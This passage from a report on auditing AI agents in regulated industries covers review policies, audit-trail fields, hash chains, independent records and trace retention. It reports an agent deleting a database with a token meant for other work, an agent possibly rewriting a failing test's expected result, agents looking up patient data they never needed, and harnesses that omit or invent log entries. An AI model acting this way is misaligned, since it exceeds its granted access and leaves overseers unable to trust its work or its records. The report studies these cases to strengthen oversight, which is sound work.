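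Industry objected to a ban based on the type of model. In its reply to the consultation, ISPE (2025) argued that plants should be able to use generative AI in critical work if they evaluate it rigorously and justify the risk. It also objected to having only two categories of use, critical and non-critical, because risk is a matter of degree. Drapeau adds that people give inconsistent answers too, and that plants manage this with training, procedures and monitoring.

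ISPE also complained that the draft does not define "direct impact", and for agents this may be the most important gap. Suppose an agent proposes changing an impurity result from 0.20 to 0.40, and Okafor must accept it before the committer saves it. The plant could argue that the agent's impact is indirect because she makes the decision. An inspector could reasonably disagree if she accepts almost everything without opening the source.

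The regulators are reconsidering the draft, which drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA inspectors' group, told O'Connell (2026) in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that the drafters would decide whether to focus on a model's impact instead of its type. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 about possible safeguards for generative AI. EMA asked the experts, among other things, whether some critical decisions are too risky for any combination of safeguards and oversight to be enough.

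EMA's work plan scheduled the inspectors' group to meet on 25 and 26 November 2026, but no final version of Annex 22 had appeared by early December. The exclusion is therefore still a proposal, and a plant that bases its plans on it should expect the wording to change.

### Automatic review in place of routine prompts

Some organisations would rather let software approve routine changes and send only unusual ones to a person. The best evidence for this approach is Anthropic's study of coding agents, in which a classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

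In its reply on clause 10.5, ISPE similarly proposed letting drug plants use automated monitoring that flags anomalies to experts, instead of having a person check every output. A simple chart of risk ratings by site could have exposed the fault that Bhandari's client missed. A program can also check individual entries by comparing every potassium result in a patient's chart with the laboratory's figure, which few people could do reliably for a whole shift.

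US drug rules normally require one person to carry out certain production steps, such as weighing ingredients, and another to check the work. Under section 211.68, automated equipment can replace one of them if a person checks that the equipment worked properly. The rule covers only certain steps, so it doesn't let a plant replace its quality unit with a classifier. But it shows that regulators can accept a machine's check when a person remains responsible for the machine.

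Automatic review is only as reliable as the information it uses. A program that relies on a wrong tablet weight will approve every wrong correction, while an experienced analyst might notice that the tablets are too small to weigh half a gram. Anthropic's study also did not test false entries, only dangerous commands.

### Detecting errors and assigning responsibility

Much of the disagreement between these policies comes from using the word "approval" for both detecting errors and making someone responsible for the result, although a procedure can do either without the other.

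If Okafor selects all 240 corrections and signs them in one minute without opening a source, the plant has a responsible person but has detected no errors. If a program instead compares every correction with the instrument files, rejects the mismatches and saves the rest without a signature, the plant has probably caught more errors, but nobody has accepted responsibility for the results.

Anthropic's catch rates show that a person may be poor at catching errors, but they do not show that FDA is wrong to require one, because FDA also needs someone with the authority to reject a document and the duty to explain it later. The Purolea letter contains no evidence that a quality unit would catch most of an agent's mistakes. Whichever method catches the most errors in a fair test is the best choice for someone who cares mainly about detection, but anyone more concerned with responsibility will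 still want a signature even if software catches more.

Making a person responsible can help catch errors if that person has a reason to look carefully and the power to refuse. It can also just give the organisation someone to blame. Adding a signature box to a chart, for example, would make it easier to blame the clinician without making the chart more accurate. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite legal research on a "double bind" for US doctors, who may be liable whether they follow harmful AI advice or ignore helpful advice. They also describe an "accountability vacuum", in which developers call their systems mere tools, hospitals point to the vendors' promises, and clinicians carry the liability.

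It makes sense to separate the two jobs. Software can compare every change with its source, while a named person approves the rule behind the changes, examines the exceptions and checks a sample. That person needs enough time and knowledge to say no. The signature should describe what the person did. Part 11 requires a signature to state its meaning, so Okafor could sign for "approved the correction rule and reviewed 12 exceptions" instead of implying that she checked 240 values. It is uncertain whether FDA would accept this as clearing "any output", so a plant should settle the question with its quality unit before relying on this approach.

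### Five sample edits

The table applies the four policies to edits from the earlier examples. Acharya's tiers and draft Annex 22 were written for the life sciences, so the hospital and brokerage rows show what would happen if those organisations adopted the same approach.

| Edit an agent proposes | A person approves every change | Approval depends on risk | No generative AI in critical uses | Automatic review |
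|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the filing category of an archived batch record | The quality unit approves it | Staff check a weekly sample | The agent may do it only if the plant considers the category non-critical | Software checks the filing rules and saves it |
| Correct an impurity result from 0.20 to 0.40 before release | The quality unit approves it | A person sees it only if the system flags it | The agent may not do it | Software checks the instrument file and saves it |
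| Enter a potassium result of 4.1 in a chart | A nurse or doctor approves it | A nurse or doctor approves it, because it affects treatment | The agent may not do it | Software checks the laboratory's figure and saves it |
| Move a trade from account A to account B | A principal approves it | A person sees it only if the system flags it | The agent may not do it | Software checks the client's instructions and saves it |
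| Change how the laboratory program rounds tablet strength | The quality unit approves it | The quality unit approves it, because it changes a regulated system | The agent may write the code, but the plant must validate the program | Software runs the tests and installs the new version if they pass |

The policies differ most on the impurity and potassium results. Software can check both edits well because each has a reliable source. Human review helps most when that source might be wrong. A hospital could reasonably let software save a potassium result that matches the laboratory's figure, and ask a nurse about one that doesn't match or is far from the patient's last result.

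For the trade, Rule 4515 requires a principal to approve the change, even if the broker's own policy would treat it as routine. The broker can still use software to gather the essential facts, such as the client's original instruction, for the principal to judge.

The filing category needs more protection than the risk tiers would give it, even though it looks trivial. The plant could require a person's approval for any category change that would make a deletion date earlier, and let the agent make all other category changes freely.

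The ban on generative AI is fairly permissive only for the rounding change. The draft restricts the models a plant uses in critical work, and a language model that helps write a program is arguably not part of that work once the program is finished. The plant can test the program before using it, because it always gives the same output for the same input. But automatic approval is riskier here than for a change to a single result, because the agent may have written the tests as well as the code, and one mistake would affect every later batch. An hour of review by a qualified person is probably more useful for this edit than for the other four.

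## What must an audit trail contain to prove what an agent did?

Suppose an inspector visits the drug plant two years after the impurity corrections and asks who changed result R-1187 and who approved the change. By then the plant may have retired the agent, and D. Okafor, who accepted the correction, may have left, so the inspector has to rely on the audit trail. The law sets minimum contents for the trail, but a trail can meet them without showing which version of an agent acted or exactly what a person approved.

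### The fields of an entry

The table shows two possible entries for the correction to R-1187. Both are true.

| Field | Weak entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | batch-ai | lab-7, software version 2.3, and the exact version of its language model |
| Person it acted for | Missing | M. Ruiz, laboratory analyst |
| Action, with exact details | "Updated result" | Add a correcting entry to R-1187 if the result is still at version 1 |
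| Old and new values | Missing | 0.20 mg/g and 0.40 mg/g |
| Permission used | Missing | The committer's permission to add correcting entries to impurity results |
| Approver | "Approved" | D. Okafor, for this exact proposal, on 9 November 2026 at 14:00 UTC |
| Time | 14:06 | 9 November 2026, 14:06:12 UTC, from the laboratory server's clock |
| Outcome | Missing | Saved as version 2 |

The inspector can learn from the weak entry only that something using a shared account changed the result at 14:06 one day. She cannot tell whether the value rose or fell, or what the approver agreed to.

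If the plant later discovers that version 2.3 of lab-7 misread some instrument files, it can use the recorded version to list every result that version handled. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format for agents, requires the software version but makes the language model's name optional. A plant should record both, because a vendor can update a hosted model while the rest of the agent stays the same.

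Recording the permission an agent used helps an investigator work out how it was able to act. In the PocketOS case, an entry naming the token would have shown at once that the agent had used a token meant for managing web domains to delete a database.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that records what the agent proposed separately from what the software ran and what changed as a result. If lab-7 proposed 0.40 and a fault in the committer saved 0.04, these records would show that the agent had not proposed the saved value. Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In tests on synthetic data, searches of the fields for policy checks and delegated tasks returned only relevant entries. With plain text searches, only 1.3 percent and 7.7 percent of the results, respectively, were relevant.

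A single timestamp may not be enough, because an entry written after an action cannot prove that a check came before it. Sharif's format therefore records whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. The committer could write one entry before saving the correction and another afterwards. If it crashes in between, staff will find an entry with no outcome and know to check whether the correction was saved.

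The trail should also include failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent fixed a real problem or found a way around the policy.

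Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule. Suppose the plant's procedure requires the quality unit to approve every correction, but the log has no field for the approver. Logging more corrections wouldn't reveal whether the quality unit approved them.

The minimum fields in the IETF (2026) draft on agent identity include the agent, the person it acted for, the tool, the requested action, the authorization decision and the time. Zhao points out that they omit the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet the draft's minimum without containing the 0.40.

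The draft requires an identifier that links related entries. The plant could put this identifier in the agent's log, the approval log and the laboratory system's audit trail. Without it, an investigator who finds two corrections to R-1187 made in the same minute may have to guess which approval belongs to which correction.

### Hash chains

Detailed entries are of little use if someone can alter them unnoticed. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same one. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash:

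hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hashing method, and ∥ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash.

A toy method lets readers follow a hash chain by hand. Each new hash is the last two digits of 3 times the previous hash plus the entry's new value in hundredths. Suppose a log holds five corrections and its chain starts from a hash of 0. The third corrected value, 0.58, is over the plant's limit of 0.50, and someone later changes it to 0.48 so that the batch appears to pass.

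| Entry | New value (mg/g) | Calculation | Hash in the log | Hash if entry 3 is 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 3 × 0 + 42 = 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 3 × 42 + 46 = 172 | 72 | 72 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 3 × 72 + 58 = 274 | 74 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 3 × 74 + 34 = 256 | 56 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 3 × 56 + 30 = 198 | 98 | 08 |

An inspector who recalculates the chain gets 64 for entry 3, but the log still contains 74, so she knows something has changed. If the culprit also replaces the 74 with 64, the mismatch moves to entry 4, because 3 × 64 + 34 ends in 26 and the log contains 56. To hide the change, the culprit has to replace all three later hashes.

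Someone with full control of the log can do that, and the new chain of 42, 72, 64, 26 and 08 will pass every check. The defence is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash that another party holds. If an outside auditor recorded 98 after entry 5, they can detect the rewrite because the hash is now 08. Both *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions, and Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, acknowledge that a privileged user could rebuild their logs, and that defending against this requires a copy held outside the system.

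Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier, because no hashes need to be rewritten. If someone deletes entries 4 and 5, the remaining hashes, 42, 72 and 74, are still correct. Only someone who holds a later hash, such as the auditor who has 98, can tell that the log used to be longer.

Checking the hashes cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If the agent made another correction between entries 2 and 3 but didn't log it, entry 3 would still follow entry 2, every hash would be correct, and the auditor's 98 would match.

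Checkpoints protect only the entries that came before them. If the plant sends one out every hour, someone who takes over the server at 14:50 can rewrite every entry since the 14:00 checkpoint and then add false entries that will verify. More frequent checkpoints shorten that period and add little overhead. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. For disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party, they publish hashes on a public blockchain, which keeps the events private. This cost $2.30 per 100,000 events in their test.

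To check one entry in a hash chain, an outsider must also work through the entries around it. Zhang's system uses a Merkle tree instead. The software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains. Proving that one entry is among 10,000 takes only 14 other hashes, or 448 bytes. A hospital could use this to prove a single chart edit in court without handing over other patients' entries.

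Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chaining and digital signatures. A signature lets an outsider confirm who wrote an entry without relying on the system that stored it. But software that holds a signing key can sign a false entry, so a signature doesn't prove that the entry is true.

### Entries that disappear by accident

A log can lose entries without any tampering. Jing measured this in the log of the approval gate described earlier, which was a plain text file on a single Windows computer. Each entry took one line, and programs were only supposed to add lines to the end.

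| Programs writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66 percent |
| 4 | 21.93 percent |
| 8 | 31.32 percent |

At the highest rate, a log of the plant's 240 corrections would lack about 75 of them. Twelve lines in Jing's file were also torn, meaning only part of each entry survived. The software that read the log skipped damaged lines without a warning, so nobody would have known about them unless a separate check counted them.

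The fix was to let only one program write at a time and to confirm that each entry had reached the disk before continuing. Jing then found no losses in five repeated tests with up to eight programs, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. The delay is well worth it for regulated records. These rates come from one simple file on one machine, and a plant whose agents rarely write at the same moment would lose less. A proper database also handles simultaneous writes much better than a text file.

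When Jing's benchmark ran its actions one after another, the same log recorded every step. A plant that tests its audit trail with only one agent could therefore approve a log that fails when eight agents share it.

If two programs read the same hash at the same moment and each adds an entry based on it, the hash chain will appear broken although nobody has tampered with it. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by sending all entries through a single writer.

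### Logs that verify but are wrong

The software that runs an agent, often called a harness, passes on the agent's tool calls and usually also writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection a hash chain gives when the harness writes a false log. They changed the coding agent aider to omit one of the model's replies from its log in 14 runs and to add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

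Harnesses also leave events out of their logs without any tampering. SWE-agent, a research coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several together, or one with an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, this left gaps in 19 logs that looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

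Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49 percent | 5 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 percent | 20 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 percent | 42 percent |
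| People (majority of three) | 37 percent | 10 percent |

Gemini caught the most, but only by suspecting two in five honest logs as well.

The researchers had much more success with a record that the harness could not alter. Separate software logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the programs that ran and the files that changed. A simple script then compared the two records in both directions. Anything that appeared only in the independent record was an omission, and anything that appeared only in the harness's log was an invention or a changed entry. The researchers fixed the rules in advance for 84 runs, and the script found 64 of the 66 alterations in them. It raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs, though it found SWE-agent's missing calls in 15 of them.

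Whether an independent record exposes a false log depends on where the record is made. In another experiment, the harness changed the output of a failed software test to a pass before showing it to the model. The record of the model's traffic therefore contained the same false result as the log. Only the record of the programs that ran, which included a code showing whether the test had passed, exposed the change, in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. All these experiments used coding tasks of seven minutes or less, so the catch rates may not carry over to longer work on regulated records.

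A regulated organisation usually already has a suitable second record in the audit trail of its system of record. The plant can compare lab-7's log with the laboratory system's trail. If a correction appears only in the laboratory system's trail, something made an edit that lab-7 did not log, and if it appears only in lab-7's log, the edit never took effect. If an agent can write directly to the database behind the laboratory system, the plant also needs a record from the database.

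Numbering changes also helps auditors find missing entries. If the laboratory system numbers each change it accepts from lab-7, and the log contains 811 and 813 but not 812, the auditor knows where to look. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents that involve several agents, numbers entries this way on each route an agent can take. It cannot reveal actions on a route that nobody monitors.

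### When evidence supports a claim

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (October 2026), Zhao asks what evidence would let an auditor confirm a statement such as "a person approves every external email". From December 2027 at the earliest, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it does not specify which records would show whether such a statement is true.

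Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records prove even one violation. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action and that each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

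Zhao gives the example of an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. Zhao narrows the firm's statement about external email to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends the email. The authorization server records this approval as a grant, which identifies the attachment by its hash.

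Three logs provide evidence of what the agent did. The agent writes one, the authorization server records grants in another, and the firm's mail gateway records each delivery in the third and computes the attachment's hash.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings let it email any address and include an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because settings do not show what the agent sent |
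| Email tx-19: the server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same file to the approved recipient at 10:02:15 | This email complied |
| Email tx-23: the agent logged a click of approval and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log has no matching grant | This email broke P-7, so the claim is contradicted |
| Email tx-31: the agent's entry names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage | Undecidable for this email |
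| The gateway delivered four emails, but the agent's log lists three | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have sent it from the same account |

Email tx-23 alone is enough to contradict the claim about March. Without it, the claim would still lack support until the auditor had matched every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant, as with tx-19. Reporting tx-31 as a violation would be wrong, because someone may have approved it during the hour for which the firm lost its records. The agent's log of three emails was signed and hash-chained, and it passed verification.

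Zhao concludes from cases like these that an auditor needs three things to support a claim about an agent: a record of the agent's actions that the agent does not write itself, an approval tied to the details of each action, and evidence that the records are complete and unaltered.

### The proofs and their assumptions

Zhao proves that no reliable rule can return "supported" when these conditions fail. He compares two possible months. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with valid grants, and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third email without a grant but doesn't log it. The agent's log is identical in both months, so a rule that reads only that log must give the same verdict for both. The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong for the second month and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first.

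Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints don't change this, because the third email never entered the log that they protect. Likewise, if only the agent records approvals, the log can be identical whether or not a person approved anything.

The proofs depend on a simplified model of the firm:

- The agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their log, but they never log an action that did not happen.
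- The authorization server and the mail gateway record accurately whatever passes through them, and the agent's team cannot alter those records.
- When the server logs an approval from a signed-in account, the account's owner gave it.

Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can write false entries as well as omit true ones, which goes against the spirit of the first assumption. Dropping that assumption would not make the agent's log more trustworthy, since it would only give the agent more ways to mislead an auditor. But it would weaken a verdict of "contradicted" when the only evidence of a violation is the agent's own entry.

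The assumption about accurate records is a strong one when a single company runs all three systems. In Zhao's example, different teams at the same firm run them, and a senior administrator might be able to change more than one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that if the operator controls an audit log, anyone who relies on it still has to trust the operator. The assumption about approvals fails if an agent can use someone's saved password.

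Zhao did not test the method on real records, and meeting the three conditions does not guarantee that a claim is supported. For example, an agent might still be able to send email without going through the gateway. The case is most useful as a model for writing better claims. The plant could replace "a person approves every AI correction" with a claim that an inspector can check: under version 3 of the approval procedure, every correcting entry that the committer added to an impurity result in November matched a proposal that a member of the quality unit had already signed. The list of corrections would come from the laboratory system's audit trail, and the approvals from the signature system.

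### A click compared with a grant

In the email case, the agent's log contained a click of approval for tx-23, but Zhao still counts the email as a violation, even if the user did click. The agent's own software wrote that entry, and a fault or malicious instructions could have produced it without anyone clicking. The authorization server is a separate system that logs an approval only after a person has signed in to it and agreed.

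A user's click also often approves less than it appears to. The agent's window might have shown "Send the summary to counsel?" while the email went to a journalist with a different file attached. P-7 requires each grant to include the recipient and the attachment's hash, so an auditor can compare what the user approved with what the gateway delivered.

An organisation can also require a grant before an action takes effect. Zhao recommends that the mail gateway check for a grant before it delivers an email. A click in the agent's window cannot provide this protection if the agent can act without it.

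A grant from a separate server may still be weak evidence. Many OAuth grants cover a broad permission, such as sending email for an hour, and don't specify a recipient. Such a grant shows that the user allowed the agent to send email in general, which would not satisfy P-7.

One approval can cover several actions and still be tied to their exact details. Under P-7, one grant can cover several documents for the same recipient. The plant could likewise have Okafor sign a fixed list of corrections and store the list's hash with her signature. The committer would recompute the hash before saving anything. If someone had changed a 0.40 to 0.44 after she signed, the hashes would differ and the committer would stop.

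A draft submitted to the IETF describes a similar arrangement for agents' requests in general. One signed record contains a hash of the exact request the server authorized, and a paired record contains a hash of the request the software then sent. An auditor can compare the two hashes without interpreting either request.

### What no log shows

The evidence for tx-19 is about as good as a log can provide, but it shows only that a signed-in user approved that recipient and that file. It does not show whether the user read the file, noticed a client's name in it or understood the policy. The same is true of Okafor's signature. The plant can also log how long she had the instrument files open, but a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

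An audit trail also cannot prove that a recorded value is correct. A wrong potassium result can have a flawless audit trail, because the laboratory figure it should match is in a different record.

Some policies depend on meaning rather than on fields, such as Zhao's example of a rule that an agent must not disclose identifying information. A log can show that the agent sent a message to an outside address, but someone has to read the message to judge whether a description such as "the mayor's youngest son" identifies a patient.

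Two independent records can match and still miss an action if the agent took it by a route that neither covers. An auditor can be more confident that nothing was missed by checking that every credential and connection the agent could have used goes through a system that keeps its own log.

An entry also does not establish who is legally responsible. The entry for R-1187 can list lab-7, Ruiz and Okafor, but if the tablet weight was wrong, a court or regulator would also want to know who maintained the product list and whether the plant had given Okafor the time and training to question it.

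## Which of an agent's own traces must be kept, and for how long?

An audit trail can point to the agent session that produced a correction, but this helps an investigator only while the session's trace still exists. The trace consists of the session's prompts, outputs, tool calls and often written reasoning. Most record rules do not mention traces, so an organisation has to work out whether a more general duty covers them.

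### The record, its audit trail and the trace

The correction to result R-1187 left information in three places. The laboratory system holds the old and new values. The audit trail shows who proposed, accepted and saved the change. The trace holds Ruiz's original request, the contents of every file lab-7 opened and any drafts it abandoned.

Under section 211.180 of the US drug rules, a plant must keep batch production and control records for at least one year after the batch expires. Part 11 requires the plant to keep the audit trail for at least as long as the records. If the plant made the tablets in November 2026 and they have a three-year shelf life, it must keep both until at least November 2030. Neither rule sets a retention period for the agent's own trace.

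Part of a trace can still be a required record because of what it contains. Section 211.194 requires laboratory records to include every calculation made in connection with a test, with its units and conversion factors. If lab-7 divided 0.20 by 0.5 and the calculation appears only in its trace, the plant has to keep that part of the trace. The plant can avoid this by putting the calculation in the correcting entry. If the entry instead gives its reason as "see agent session 5521", the plant has to keep the trace of that session, because the audit trail makes no sense without it.

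When a principal approves moving a trade from one account to another, FINRA Rule 4515 requires the broker to document the essential facts the principal relied on and keep them for three years. If those facts came from an agent's summary, the broker has to preserve them even if no rule covers the prompts behind the summary.

### Are prompts "communications" under Rule 17a-4?

Rule 17a-4(b)(4) requires a broker to keep the communications it sends and receives, including internal memoranda, for three years if they relate to its "business as such". The records must be easily accessible for the first two years. Neither the SEC nor FINRA has decided whether the rule covers an employee's prompts to an AI system and the system's responses.

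*AI Prompts and Responses* (Diamond and Sheridan, Business Law Today, 2026) describes a hypothetical compliance officer who asks his personal ChatGPT account to draft a supervisory procedure. His firm adopts the draft, which lacks some key elements, and FINRA asks who wrote it. The officer did not keep the prompts or responses, so FINRA accuses the firm of failing to keep records and failing to supervise him.

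The firm could reply that communication is between people, and that a prompt is more like a search query or an instruction to a spreadsheet. It could add that a compliance procedure is not part of its "business as such", which is trading securities. Diamond and Sheridan also suggest that the rule's mention of inter-office memoranda may limit which one-sided documents it covers. This last argument is weak because the rule introduces the memoranda with "including", which normally signals an example.

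On the other side, a chatbot session looks like an exchange of messages, and the prompts could show an examiner how the firm reached a decision. Diamond and Sheridan also argue that a prompt is an indirect communication with the AI company's employees, who may review it. That argument is too broad, because it would count almost anything typed into online software as a communication. It also would not cover a model running on the broker's own servers.

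Their remaining argument is that FINRA already treats some AI output as communication. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), which proposes changes to the rule on communications with the public, repeats that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system generates them, and adds that a chatbot's messages can count as correspondence or retail communications. A broker should therefore keep any message that its agent sends to a client. But a prompt that an employee types to an internal agent never reaches a client, so the notice does not settle whether the broker must keep it.

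The "business as such" objection is much weaker for an agent that edits a broker's books than for one that drafts procedures, because an instruction to move 1,000 shares between client accounts plainly concerns the securities business. In February 2026, a federal court refused to dismiss a recordkeeping charge against the broker Arete Wealth Management over its representatives' text messages. According to Choe and Patrone of the law firm Milbank, the court rejected the argument that "business as such" is unconstitutionally vague and readily applied the phrase to messages about customer solicitations and investments. Those messages were between people, so the court did not have to decide whether a prompt is a communication.

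Much of an agent's trace is less conversational than a chat session. One request from an employee may lead to 300 tool calls, most of them database queries that nobody reads. A broker could reasonably treat the request and the final answer as communications and the queries in between as commands. *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, from the law firm Snell & Wilmer, recommends more broadly that brokers keep logs of tool calls, data fetches and "decision pathways" as Rule 17a-4 records. This advice is cautious and goes beyond settled law.

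The generative AI section of FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) says that a firm's monitoring "may include storing prompt and output logs" and tracking which model version it used and when. The report does not require firms to do either, and it gives no retention period. Saurack reports that firms are moving toward treating AI interactions as records, and he recommends doing so by default for any that involve customer information.

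SIFMA, the main US trade association for brokers and investment banks, wants the opposite rule. In its letter to the SEC, *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), it asked the agency to exclude all inputs to and outputs from AI tools because they do not pass between natural persons. SIFMA's draft wording covers communications between a broker's registered staff and customers or other brokers, and those sent to registered staff within the firm. Because an agent is not a registered person, the draft, if read literally, might not cover a message that an agent sent to a client by itself, although FINRA would hold the firm responsible for that message.

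### The SEC's plan to revisit the rule

The SEC's 2026 agenda, published on 7 July, includes a proposal to clarify "business as such", expected in October 2026 according to Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda Key Takeaways for Investment Advisers and Investment Companies* (2026). The rule has used the phrase since 1961 without defining it, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026). The SEC labels the item "deregulatory", so it probably intends to narrow the duty.

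No proposal had appeared by early December 2026. The missed date is only weak evidence of a change of plan, because the SEC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2026) cautions that its dates are uncertain and that the agency does not have to act on any item. The items also reflect only the Chairman's priorities. The law firm Gibson Dunn expects that others at the SEC may be less willing to narrow a rule that the agency modernised in 2022.

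Even a clear definition of "business as such" might not help brokers much with agents, because it is harder to decide what counts as a communication. A parallel plan for investment advisers could come closer to settling that. According to Securities Law Blog's *The SEC'S 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), it would address electronic communications and take account of technological developments since the SEC adopted the advisers' rule. Advisers must currently keep communications for five years.

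Until the SEC acts, brokers have to judge the risk of enforcement. Under its previous leadership, the SEC collected more than $2 billion in roughly 100 cases against firms that had failed to keep business messages. Choe and Patrone found no similar SEC settlements after January 2025, though FINRA fined one broker $750,000 in early 2026. Diamond and Sheridan think the current SEC is unlikely to seek large penalties over AI prompts.

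A broker should not rely too much on this. If prompts are communications, one written in December 2026 must be kept until December 2029, almost a year into the next presidential term, when the SEC may have different priorities. The broker cannot recreate a deleted prompt if the policy changes. If an agent edits the books, it makes sense for the broker to keep at least the requests, the final answers and every tool call made to change something, even if it failed.

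### Hospitals and the EU AI Act

HIPAA's Security Rule requires a hospital to keep its security policies and written records of any action, activity or assessment that the rule requires it to document. The hospital must keep each document for six years from the date it was created or last in effect, whichever is later.

It is unclear whether hospitals must keep access logs for six years. The rule requires hospitals to record activity in their systems and review those records regularly, but it does not list the logs among the documents they must keep that long. A hospital could argue that it needs to keep only its report of each review, not the millions of log lines behind it. Keeping the logs for six years is safer, because without them the hospital may be unable to show what its staff reviewed.

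An agent trace may have to serve as an access log. If several agents share an account, the traces may be the only evidence of which one opened a chart. A hospital that deleted traces after 30 days would then lose information it might have to produce years later.

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require the developer of a high-risk system, and the organisation using it, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Zhao reports that the Act's logging duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

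Six months is short compared with the life of most regulated records. A customer refused a loan in January might not complain until September. Banks generally have to keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law requires, so they may have to keep them for longer. The Act does not expressly require logs to contain prompts or written reasoning, and a system could probably comply with a much less detailed log. If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor contract should give the organisation using the agent access to the logs.

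| Setting | Edited record | Audit trail | Agent trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug plant | At least one year after the batch expires | At least as long as the record | No separate period, but required calculations must survive |
| US hospital | State law usually sets the period for charts, and Medicare requires at least five years | Six years for required documentation, which may include access logs | No separate period |
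| US broker | Six years for the main ledgers and three for communications | As long as the record, if the broker uses the audit-trail option | Three years if prompts and outputs are communications, which is unsettled |
| High-risk AI system in the EU | Other laws set the period | Other laws set the period | At least six months for automatic logs |

### A sandbox deleted after each run

Deleting a disposable sandbox can destroy the only evidence of how a change came about. Suppose an agent repaired the plant's import program in a micro-VM, which the plant deleted once the pull request was ready. Eight months later, an investigator finds that the program rounds 0.52 milligrams per gram to 0.5, so a batch over the limit passes, and that one of the agent's tests requires this result.

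The accepted code contains the bad test but does not show where it came from. The agent may have misunderstood the limit from the start, or it may have written a correct test, seen the program fail it, and then changed the expected answer. The second case would be more worrying, because the agent might have altered other tests in the same way. The command history would have shown which happened, but the plant deleted it along with the micro-VM.

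The deletion may have been lawful. If the plant repeated its validation tests on a copy of the live system and kept the results, it may have met its recordkeeping duties and still be unable to answer the investigator. If it relied on the sandbox's test results for validation, it destroyed evidence it had to keep. A sandbox may also hold original data. When an instrument sends readings to an agent for processing before they reach the laboratory system, the sandbox files are the first record of those readings, and the plant cannot treat them as disposable.

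A program outside the sandbox can prevent this loss by copying out the starting version of the code, the commands, the test results and the file changes. The plant should delete the sandbox only after the program confirms the copy is complete. The agent should not choose what to export, because it could leave out failed tests. If the plant expects a lawsuit or an investigation, it must also suspend automatic deletion of anything relevant.

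### Traces that copy patient and client data

A full trace copies everything the agent read. An agent that checks potassium results overnight may open hundreds of charts, and all the data the chart system returns will be in its trace. In the silent-access study described earlier, some agents looked up names and addresses that they never mentioned in their answers. A hospital would need the trace to discover such a lookup, but the trace also holds a second copy of those names and addresses.

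HIPAA protects patient information copied into an agent's traces just as it protects the chart, and a vendor that stores the traces must sign a contract to safeguard that information. Engineers who open traces to fix the agent are also reading patient information. If doctors base decisions on an agent's summaries, patients may have a right to see those summaries, so the hospital should decide whether they belong in the chart before it sets a deletion date.

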